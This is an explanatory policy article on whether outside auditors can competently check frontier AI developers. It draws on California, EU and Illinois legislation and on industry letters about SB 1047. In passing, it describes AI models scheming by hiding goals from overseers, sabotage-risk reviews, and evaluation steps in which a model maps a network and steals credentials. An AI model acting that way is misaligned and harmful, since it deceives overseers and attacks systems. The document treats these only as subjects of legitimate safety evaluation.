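# AI Developers' Claims That Outside Auditors Lack Competence

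## What mandatory audits would require, and who would carry them out

A mandatory AI audit is a check on a company's safety work that the law requires the company to get from an outside party. Since 2024, legislators in three American states and European Union officials have proposed such audits for developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Developers, and trade associations representing some of them, have often responded that outside auditors lack the competence to do the work.

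One of these proposals was an audit clause that Senator Scott Wiener agreed in July 2025 to add to SB 53, his California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. It would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year, starting on January 1, 2030. The clause had been removed by September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists the removal first among the concessions to the bill's opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill without the clause later that month.

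The lost audit clause appears in full in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53* (2025), from the July hearing. It required the auditor to determine whether the developer had substantially complied over the past year with its safety protocol, its written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. It did not require the auditor to test any models. The developer had to give the auditor whatever access to its files the job reasonably required. The auditor had to assign at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of AI models, and then send a summary to the state's Attorney General within 30 days. An auditor who broke these rules could be fined up to $10,000, and a developer could be fined up to $10 million.

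### Reading the records and testing the model

The companies in question make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computing that goes into training as a stand-in. SB 53 and its predecessor SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as additions or multiplications. A chip that does a thousand trillion operations a second would take over 3,000 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25. SB 1047 would also have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 as enacted puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

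An outside auditor's work at such a company would depend on which of two kinds of audit the law requires. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law, or its own safety protocol, requires. Suppose the developer has promised in its protocol to test, before each release, whether the new model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The auditor asks for the test plan, the logs, the results and the minutes of the meeting at which management approved the release. If the logs show that the test was run a week after the release, the developer broke its promise, and the auditor can establish that without knowing any biology. Other cases take more judgment. If the developer ran the test with only half of the planned questions, the auditor would have to know something about testing to decide whether it had "substantially" complied.

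The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made this kind of reading easier by requiring a developer to write its protocol in objective terms, with enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The developer would have tested its own models and kept records complete enough for others to repeat the tests. From January 2026, an auditor with access to unredacted documents would have inspected the developer every year. The lead auditor would have had to sign a report on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any breaches, and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had the power to enforce it.

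The other job is model evaluation, in which the tester works on the model itself to find out what it can do or tends to do. In a simulated network attack, for example, the tester builds a copy of a company's network out of virtual machines, gives the model a command line on one of them, and sets it a goal, such as stealing a file from a protected server. The model has to map the network, find a machine with a known weakness, take a password from it, and use that password to reach the next machine. The tester records how far the model gets.

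How far the model gets depends partly on the tester. A failed attempt may succeed with a better prompt, a tool that lets the model keep notes, more computing time, extra training on similar tasks, or a version of the model whose safeguards the developer has removed. Finding out which of these helps, so that the model shows its full ability, is called elicitation. Completing the attack proves that the model is capable of it, but a test can't establish the upper limit of the model's ability, because a model that fails under one set of conditions might succeed under another. To account for this, SB 1047 would have required the developer's protocol to describe how its tests dealt with later changes to a model, including further training, new tools and the removal of safeguards. The auditor would only have checked that the developer had met this requirement.

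Compliance audits and model evaluations both depend on access, meaning what the developer lets the outsider see and use. A compliance audit mostly requires access to documents and staff. A model evaluation requires access to the model, often before its release, along with computing power and enough time to do the elicitation properly.

People in the debate do not always distinguish compliance audits from third-party evaluations. After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which noted that some commenters on its March 2025 draft report used "audits" to mean third-party evaluations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then quoted the group's case for third-party risk assessment in support of the SB 53 clause, which required a compliance audit. The group's case rests partly on the thousands of people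 outside the companies who are willing to probe models for risks. The distinction matters for any claim about competence, since a person can be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other.

### The outside testers

The British and American governments each run an institute that tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is publicly funded and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, who do not pay for the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the American National Institute of Standards and Technology and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is also publicly funded and has relied on voluntary agreements for access to models.

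METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. Donors fund it, and it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023 as a non-profit, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goal while hiding it from the people in charge. It has combined grants with contract work for developers.

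Irregular is a private security firm that was called Pattern Labs until 2025. It builds simulated attacks of the kind described above. It has investors, and its customers are developers.

Accounting firms, the largest of which are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, specialize in compliance audits. They work under contract to the company whose controls they examine, as they do in a financial audit. Some already check companies' security controls and management of AI against general standards, but few of their staff have tried to elicit a dangerous capability from a model.

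SB 1047 and the SB 53 clause both left the developer to hire its own auditor, so in practice the developer pays. That suits a security or accounting firm, but a body like METR would need other funding for the work or a change of policy. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed government funding or a common pool so that evaluators need not depend on the developer they examine. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the framework at length.

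### The proposals so far

Of the seven measures in the table, only the EU's Code of Practice calls for outsiders to evaluate models. The other six either require compliance audits or regulate the people who perform them.

| Measure | Date | What it demanded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Compliance audit every year from 2026 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
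| California SB 53 | July 2025 version | Compliance audit every year from 2030 | Became law in September 2025 without the audit clause |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Model evaluation by independent outsiders, with exemptions | Final; voluntary for developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Early version, 2025 | Independent compliance audit | Became law in December 2025 without an audit duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed May 2026 | Compliance audit every year | With the governor on July 1, 2026; he had signalled that he would sign |
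| California AB 1405 | Introduced February 2025 | No duty to have an audit; auditors must register | Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Amended version, June 2026 | No duty to have an audit; state standards for auditors | Newsom signed a revised version on September 9, 2026 |

*SB 1047* (2024), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in June of that year. That version would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before putting a model on the market. By August, the yearly report had replaced the certificate.

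Providers of general-purpose models can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter commits to having independent external evaluators test its riskiest models. It is exempt in some cases, including when it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act does not require audits. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the audit requirement arguably the most significant difference between the RAISE Act and SB 53, but it was citing an early print of the New York bill. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

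Illinois therefore has the most demanding audit provisions of the three states. SB 315 covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and largely follows SB 53 but adds a yearly audit. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The report must describe the method and list everyone who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

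California legislators meanwhile repeatedly proposed audits and then removed them. As with SB 53, they dropped independent audit requirements from earlier versions of bills on companion chatbots (SB 243 and AB 1064) and AI in health care (SB 503). The version of AB 1405 that came before the Senate Judiciary Committee would have required auditors to enrol with the state and meet minimum standards (*AB 1405*, 2025). The bill had passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee held it back on August 29, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). It became law a year later alongside SB 813.

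Neither of California's two new AI auditing laws obliges a developer to have an audit, according to the legal summary in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the state from January 1, 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which makes it a compliance audit. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organization, for auditors who can show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer sued over harm from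 its model may cite an audit it has had, but the audit does not settle the case.

Newsom soon built on both. His executive order of September 18, 2026 brought the opening of the register forward to 2027 and gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16, 2026 to advise on stronger measures, including stationing verification organizations inside developers' offices.

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, under which a large developer would retain a federally licensed verification organization twice a year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that organization would verify compliance and also assess whether the developer's safety framework is adequate. Assessing adequacy requires more of an auditor than the SB 53 clause did, because a developer can fully comply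 with a weak framework.

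## What the competence claim says, and what it would have to prove

The claim that outside auditors lack competence sounds like a judgment of their ability, but it often covers other complaints as well. The California working group asked for comments on its draft report in March 2025. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), listed the worries about outside evaluation in a single sentence: the ecosystem of evaluators was immature, standards and a science of measurement were missing, and evaluators had trouble getting access to models. "Immature" could mean that evaluators lack skill, or just that there are few of them. The missing standards and the trouble with access would remain even if every evaluator were excellent.

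A developer who objects to a mandate may be claiming any of five things: outsiders lack the skill, there are too few of them, no standards exist to judge them by, they lack access, or developers cannot trust them with secrets. Only the first concerns ability. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have to change for the problem to disappear.

### Lack of skill and four other problems

Suppose a developer hires two testers to run a simulated network attack. The first has spent five years getting models to show what they can do. She gets two days and the ordinary version of the model, with its safeguards on. She spends the first day connecting her tools, and on the second the model refuses half of her instructions. She reports that it did not reach the protected server. The second tester has just left university. He gets two months, a version without safeguards, access to the model's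 reasoning and all the computing power he asks for. He copies a prompt from a public test, runs it a few hundred times, and reports the same result.

Someone who read only the results would think the two testers were equally good. With the novice's two months and access, the expert would probably have found out whether the model could complete the attack. Another two months would help the novice little unless someone taught him elicitation. A lack of skill is the problem only if training the tester, or using a better one, would solve it.

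Access is the problem if the same tester would succeed when the developer let her see or use more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this in a simulation. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could use, and how much of the audited model's internal activity it could read. For each combination they kept the best score from a range of designs, so that differences in the scores would mostly reflect the resources. Access to internal activity was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as its real one. More queries and a larger auditor mattered more when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Both tasks used small models trained for the purpose, so the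 scores don't show how much access a human tester of a frontier model needs. But they do show that an auditor can fail for lack of resources even when its design is as good as the researchers could make it, and that extra queries or computing can sometimes make up for limited access.

A shortage of testers is easier to recognize. Suppose the law covers twenty developers, and three firms can each audit four of them a year. All twelve audits are good, but eight developers have nobody to hire. More firms, a narrower law or a later start date would solve this, but more training for the existing auditors would not. Hiring quickly to fill the gap could leave firms with less skilled auditors, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists rapid growth without a loss of quality among the most urgent challenges for the auditing industry it proposes. Some of its authors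 work at METR and Apollo Research, which might expect to get some of the work.

Where no standards exist, a developer may be unable to tell a good audit firm from a bad one. Accreditation would help it choose, but would not make the good firm any better. California has made a start with AB 1405, which pairs an auditor registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The lack of standards can also hold back skill, because auditors cannot easily train for a job that nobody has defined. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports a shortage of certifications, educational programs and agreed metrics.

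The worry about secrets applies to skilled auditors as much as unskilled ones. An auditor who reads a developer's security plans learns where its weaknesses are, and may store her notes carelessly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. It recommends precautions from other sensitive industries: vetting reviewers like new employees, showing them documents in a supervised room, and logging every file they open. If such measures reduce the risk enough, the objection no longer holds, even though the auditor's technical skill is unchanged.

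The EU's Code of Practice addresses several of these problems separately. According to *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the Code requires external evaluators to have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. It also requires the developer to give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards.

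### The argument against a mandate

To get from a lack of skill to the conclusion that lawmakers should not require an audit, a developer needs five premises:

1. The work that the law requires takes a certain skill.
2. Outsiders lack that skill.
3. They cannot gain it by the date on which the duty starts.
4. A poor audit is worse than none.
5. The developer's own assessment is a better substitute.

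The conclusion fails if any of these premises is false. If the work doesn't require the skill, it doesn't matter that outsiders lack it. If outsiders have it, or will have it in time, lawmakers have no reason to expect poor audits. And if a poor audit still does some good, lawmakers may prefer it to no audit.

The argument also needs the premise about the developer's own assessment, though the reason is less obvious. A lawmaker who accepts the other four premises could still conclude that a developer should not release a powerful model until a competent outsider can check it. To rule that out, the developer has to show that its own assessment can do what the audit was meant to do.

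The premise about dates concerns only the date in one bill, so lawmakers could answer it by setting a later one. A developer who rejects mandates altogether also has to show that outsiders will not gain the skill by any date lawmakers could reasonably choose.

A developer that asks only for a delay has much less to prove. It has to show that outsiders lack a skill the work requires, that they will still lack it on the proposed date, and that audits before then would not be worth their cost. Its self-assessment only has to be tolerable for a few years. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) accepted similar reasoning when it gave the auditing market a "four-year runway" before the SB 53 audits would begin.

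A developer that asks for a narrower audit has even less to prove, because its claim only concerns the work it wants removed. For example, the draft Great American AI Act would require auditors to judge whether a safety framework is adequate. Someone who doubts that any auditor can do this could ask Congress to drop that task and keep the compliance check.

The other four complaints usually lead to amendments too. If there are too few auditors, lawmakers can apply the mandate to the largest developers first. If auditors lack access, the law can require it, as the SB 53 clause did for documents. Lawmakers can also write standards or set terms for confidentiality. A developer who wants no mandate at all has to explain why none of these changes would be enough.

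### The skill that each audit takes

SB 1047 and the SB 53 clause called for compliance audits. Homewood and colleagues considered who could do such audits for developers that volunteer for them. They rated six kinds of firm on several criteria, three of which appear below.

| Kind of firm | Expertise in AI | Expertise in compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
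| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and the researchers did not test any of the firms. Still, the opposite strengths of the accounting and evaluation firms are striking. Homewood and colleagues suggest that two or more firms could work together, though this would make contracts more complicated and cause some confusion over who is responsible for a mistake. The SB 53 clause would have required a similar mix of expertise.

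Such an auditor could catch a skipped or late test without ever having elicited a dangerous capability. External evaluators under the EU code need elicitation skill. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires model evaluations to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what people misusing the model could achieve. An evaluator who falls short may report that a dangerous model is harmless, and readers of the report may have no way to notice. A lack of elicitation skill therefore counts heavily against an outsider who evaluates models for the EU code, and much less against one who would have checked compliance in California.

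The competence claim still has some merit in California, because the skill a compliance audit requires depends on what the developer has promised. If a developer promises in its protocol to use the best available elicitation, the auditor has to know what that is. Vague promises call for a clearer protocol instead, because technical skill does not help an auditor decide whether a company has kept a promise with no definite meaning. Homewood and colleagues point out, for example, that OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first safety framework as "speculative".

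The case for SB 53's audit clause also went beyond what the clause required. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to encourage a market of auditors who could both verify compliance and evaluate "whether appropriate methodologies are being used" to reduce catastrophic risks. Evaluating methodologies would take much more technical knowledge. A developer with no objection to the narrower audit that the clause required could still reasonably doubt that enough auditors were ready to evaluate methodologies.

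### When a poor audit is worse than none

A poor audit can do harm when people trust it more than it deserves. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer in ten breaks its safety protocol in a given year, and that a weak auditor catches three in ten of those breaches and never falsely accuses a developer. After a clean report, the chance that the developer broke its protocol falls from 10% to about 7%. A customer who knows how weak the auditor is will stay almost as careful as before. A customer who thinks the auditor catches 95% of breaches will put the chance at about half a percent, and may stop asking questions. The audit is then worse than no audit only if this misplaced trust does more damage than catching the breaches prevents.

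*Auditing of AI (2024)* draws on the history of workplace, food and aviation safety to warn that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which creates a false sense of security and makes accidents more likely.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in detail for software that American forensic laboratories use to analyze DNA from crime scenes. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations fit the sample, for instance that the defendant's DNA is in the mixture and that it is not. A laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases, and a 2020 standard called ASB 018 sets out how. The paper treats these tests as audits, compares five published reports with the standard, and finds that all five could count as compliant.

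They also fell short of the standard's purpose. Its drafters wanted laboratories to restrict the use of the software wherever testing exposed failures. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures, set no such limits, and left out details that others would need to verify their claims. The standard permitted this because it required them to "address" or "consider" various matters without specifying what tests that involved. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge nevertheless treated compliance as a point in favor of admitting the software's results.

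The study covers only five reports, and it does not establish that the software gave a wrong answer in any trial. It does support the claim that a weak audit can lend credibility to a system that nobody has properly checked. But the weakness came from the wording of the standard, and more skilled examiners could have met the same loose requirements. The laboratories were also testing software they wanted to use. The case is therefore evidence of false assurance from self-assessment, the alternative that opponents of a mandate propose.

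Financial pressure can also lead auditors to give false assurance. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors have a reason to go easy on large clients they want to keep. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. The auditors in both cases were major, skilled accounting firms. An AI audit firm with a handful of possible clients would face similar pressure, however well it understood the models.

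Lawmakers would have to weigh these harms against what even a weak audit achieves. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, according to research that Homewood and colleagues cite, so an audit can do some good before it begins. Lawmakers can also reduce the harm by requiring auditors to state what they could not check. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud although the auditor has promised less. To avoid a similar gap, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, which would help only if readers understood them. They range from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. The researchers concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

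A poor audit can therefore be worse than none, but whether a particular audit is worse depends on who relies on it and what they would have done without it. A developer who makes this objection would have to say who the audit would mislead, and why a candid statement of its limits would not protect them.

### The developer's own assessment

Self-assessment solves most of the five problems, because the developer employs people with the skill, gives them full access, and keeps its secrets inside the company. *Addressing the regulatory gap (2024)*, which argues for third-party audits, grants that developers know their systems best and can step in at any stage of the design. Self-assessment does not solve the lack of standards, because without standards nobody can tell whether the developer's own tests are any good.

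The main objection is that the developer has an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet the company's release date. They also warn of groupthink, in which people who work closely together stop voicing their doubts. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of where this can lead. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after American regulators had left much of the certification to Boeing. Even if a manufacturer's engineers know more about an aircraft than anyone else, that doesn't ensure they will protect the people who fly in it.

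Bommasani and colleagues argue that, even without a conflict of interest, developers alone are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", especially its risks, and that a wider range of people would notice what a company's own staff miss. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, although fear of retaliation can keep them silent in front of reviewers too.

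Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. This undermines the case for replacing outside audits with self-assessment, since one purpose of an outside audit is to give customers and regulators a reason to believe the developer. Defenders of self-assessment can fairly reply that the same distrust limits false assurance, because a mistaken self-assessment will mislead fewer people than a mistaken report from an independent auditor. But if customers and regulators do come to believe self-assessments, they are open to the same false assurance that the developer warned about.

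SB 1047 would have required both self-assessment and an outside check, so the relevant comparison is between self-assessment alone and the two together. Adding a weak outside check makes matters worse only if it causes someone to take less care or draws staff away from more useful safety work.

The two can also be combined so that each makes up for a weakness in the other. METR has reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels. In a review like this, the developer does the hands-on testing and the outsider judges whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. That probably takes less elicitation skill than rerunning every test, but it leaves the outsider dependent on the evidence the developer provides.

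## Hands-on knowledge that only developers have: the debate over SB 1047

One version of the competence claim is that judging a frontier model takes experience that people can gain only by building one at a developer. If so, almost no outsider would be qualified, and training courses and later deadlines would do little to help.

The idea is plausible for model evaluation. Suppose an engineer has spent a year teaching a model to use software tools, and she knows that it makes silly mistakes when commands aren't in the format her team used. An outside tester who uses a different format sees the model fail a simulated network attack and reports that it lacks the ability. The engineer would look at the same log and suspect the format. She would also have a rough idea of how much an extra week of training might help, because she has watched earlier versions improve.

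Yet hardly anyone made this argument about auditors in the debate over SB 1047. Of eleven letters that developers, investors, business associations and members of Congress wrote about the bill between May and September 2024, only two mention auditors, and neither says auditors lack skill. When the writers doubted anyone's knowledge, it was usually the state of California's.

### The "art" of eliciting capabilities

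A year earlier, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had accepted much of the premise but drawn the opposite conclusion. Their paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed safety standards for the most capable models. Eight of the 24 authors listed affiliations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere. None came from Anthropic. They did not speak for their employers, so the paper is evidence of what some people at these companies thought, not of company policy.

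They wrote that getting a new model to show its capabilities is often an "art", so auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, should be "sufficiently expert and experienced in interacting with state-of-the-art AI models". Interacting with models is different from building them. An outsider who has tested every major model for three years may have more experience interacting with them than an engineer who has spent those years cleaning training data for one company.

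Because the work is hard, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to bring in outside experts, particularly before release. They said these experts could include staff of government agencies. They also wanted the experts to have enough access, money and time, partly because a shallow audit can give false assurance. They cited a survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that companies working towards human-level AI should commission third-party audits and red-teaming.

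Anderljung and colleagues were more worried about regulators. An agency that knows far less than the companies it oversees may come to depend on them and serve their interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. The researchers wanted governments to hire and train experts, draw on independent advice, and make former regulators wait before taking jobs in the industry. If the claim about building experience is right, and only people who have built frontier models can judge them, capture is harder to prevent because a regulator has to recruit from the companies it regulates.

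### Anthropic's objection to the state

The July 2024 version of SB 1047 would have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state government to write guidance for developers. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if lawmakers changed it. Among other things, it objected that state agencies that "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models" would define and enforce standards in a fast-moving field.

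This is close to the claim that outside auditors lack competence, but Anthropic was talking about who should write and enforce the rules. It did not mention auditors, even though the bill already required audits. One amendment it requested would have helped outside testers by removing wording that might have barred them from testing a model before the developer had.

Anthropic cited its experience with its own safety protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, but they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic concluded that safety practices were too new for the state to prescribe, and that an agency could be wrong about what works.

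That is a good reason not to fix detailed rules in law, but a weaker reason to leave the judgment to developers, because the people who wrote the ambiguous policy had ample firsthand experience. An outside reader might have spotted some of the ambiguities sooner. The SB 53 audit clause later made looking for them part of the auditor's job.

Another of Anthropic's amendments would have made outside checks harder. Anthropic asked lawmakers to expect less precision in test procedures and not to insist that outsiders be able to reproduce them exactly. It argued that training can take months and that a developer can't fully describe every later test before training starts. This is a fair practical point, but an outsider who can't repeat a test has to rely more on the developer's word. Some of what looks like a developer's special knowledge is just information it has not written down. The final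 bill still required that others be able to repeat the tests.

Instead of state standards, Anthropic proposed what it called deterrence. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could step in only in narrow cases, such as a false statement about the protocol or an imminent catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer was liable. Anthropic argued that this would use developers' "specialized knowledge" and spare the state from acquiring it.

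But under this plan a court would still have to judge the protocol, after the disaster. Judges and jurors have no firsthand experience of developing frontier models either. They would rely on expert witnesses, and if courts can find competent outside experts for a trial, it is hard to see why such experts could not have reviewed the protocol earlier. Anthropic could reply that a court has hindsight. It knows which risk materialized and only has to decide whether the protocol dealt with it properly, while an auditor has to consider every risk in advance. That makes the auditor's job harder, but experience developing models would not give an auditor hindsight.

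### Anthropic's second letter

Lawmakers adopted many of Anthropic's amendments in August and dropped the Frontier Model Division. The amended bill gave some of the division's powers to the Government Operations Agency and let the agency set binding requirements for the private auditors who would do the yearly compliance audits.

In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain, and named the audit arrangements among his remaining concerns (Anthropic, 2024). The agency's guidance on safety protocols would not be binding, but the agency would also shape the conditions of a mandatory audit. Amodei feared that the state might end up enforcing its views through these audits before any harm had occurred, although he did not expect it to. He wrote that audits might miss the core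 safety questions if the state handled this badly, but that handling it well could produce clear standards and "a well-functioning audit ecosystem".

Amodei came closer to a claim about outsiders in general when he wrote in the letter that AI companies are "currently better positioned than most other actors" to work out which practices best prevent risk. He used this to argue for rewarding good outcomes instead of prescribing rules. In the same letter, he named third-party auditors as one way to make regulation adaptable and suggested a system of private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes. He also complained that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety plans.

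These positions are consistent. A laboratory's staff may know better than anyone how to contain a dangerous virus, and an inspector can still check whether they locked the freezer. Most of the SB 1047 audit would have been this kind of checking.

The exception, as Amodei pointed out, was that auditors would have to measure compliance with the whole bill, including the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic's claim that companies were best placed to learn which precautions work does bear on auditors here, because they would need that knowledge to decide whether a developer was careful enough. But reasonable care also depends on what other careful companies do, and an auditor who has examined four developers may know more about that than the staff of any one of them.

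### Whose knowledge the other letters doubted

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright, also on August 21. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, especially where chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are concerned. He credited federal bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council, and the defense and intelligence agencies with "in-depth policy and technical expertise". He feared that states would compete with these bodies for scarce specialists and spread the available expertise too thinly.

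Kwon did not mention auditors, but his argument is relevant to the claim about experience building models. None of these agencies was a frontier developer, yet OpenAI was willing to rely on their judgment because they know about weapons and national security.

In June, Meta objected that lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

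Of the eleven opponents, only Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, said that the audits themselves would be difficult. In an August 2 letter to Senator Wiener, it objected that there were no standard metrics for AI safety, which would make things "challenging for both auditors and the businesses" that had to hire them. It also warned that competitors could use a public records request to obtain confidential information in the reports. Better training for auditors would solve neither problem.

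The trade associations mostly wanted federal or international bodies to set the standards. In May, the California Chamber of Commerce and nine other associations, including the software industry's SIIA (2024), objected to letting the new state division develop "novel safety tests and benchmarks". They preferred tests and benchmarks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization.

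The same coalition objected to the bill's definition of a hazardous capability, which at that stage included capabilities that appeared only after "third-party experts" had modified the model to demonstrate them. The associations thought this far too broad because it made developers responsible for what a model could do once outsiders had essentially broken its safeguards. Chamber of Progress (2024), another industry association, had quoted the clause in April as an example of having to guard against "every conceivable harm". The objection only matters if some outsiders are skilled enough to bring out abilities that the model does not normally show, so a developer who shares it can't easily argue that outsiders are hopeless at elicitation.

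By late August the associations were asking Newsom for a veto. SIIA (2024), this time with the Consumer Technology Association, wrote that there were no standards for measuring the risks of frontier models. It trusted the federal AI Safety Institute to bring together the experts and computing power that evaluations need. In a joint letter, NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups focused on the harm to innovation and on risks they considered purely theoretical. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) argued that the bill was premature and duplicated federal work. On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained about liability, vague terms and the duty of computing providers to identify their customers.

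None of these four letters mentions auditors, although the bill already included the yearly audit. The associations may still have objected to audits, since a lobbyist with three pages will choose the arguments most likely to persuade a governor, and liability probably seemed stronger. But they evidently didn't think that auditors' lack of skill was among their best arguments.

TechNet, which had signed the California Chamber's letters of May and September 2024, spoke more plainly a year later, when it joined a coalition against AB 1018, another California bill, on automated decision systems. The coalition called developers "fully competent" to carry out their own assessments and an AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" (TechNet, 2025). It objected that there were hardly any auditors, but did not say that the existing ones were bad at the work.

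### The objection from Congress

The most serious technical doubts came from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. She alone signed a letter of August 7, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill "significantly underdeveloped". For example, she wrote, a developer could not confidently determine whether its system could cause a "critical harm", the bill's term for outcomes such as mass casualties, because the standardized evaluations needed to do so did not yet exist.

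If Lofgren was right, the developer could not be confident of the answer either, despite having built the system. Her argument is therefore an objection to developers' self-assessments as well as outside evaluations. It is a weaker objection to compliance audits, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised even if the tests are crude.

Seven other California Democrats joined Lofgren on August 15 in asking Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in that form. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that they doubted a developer could certify how others would use its products without infringing users' rights. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated that the science was underdeveloped and described AI safety as "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". They welcomed the bill's new public reporting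 requirements, which they thought would show more of the models' true risks. Neither of Lofgren's letters mentions auditors.

### The replies and the veto

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was a little unfair, because Kwon had objected to giving enforcement powers to the Attorney General and a new state board, though he had not criticised the audits.

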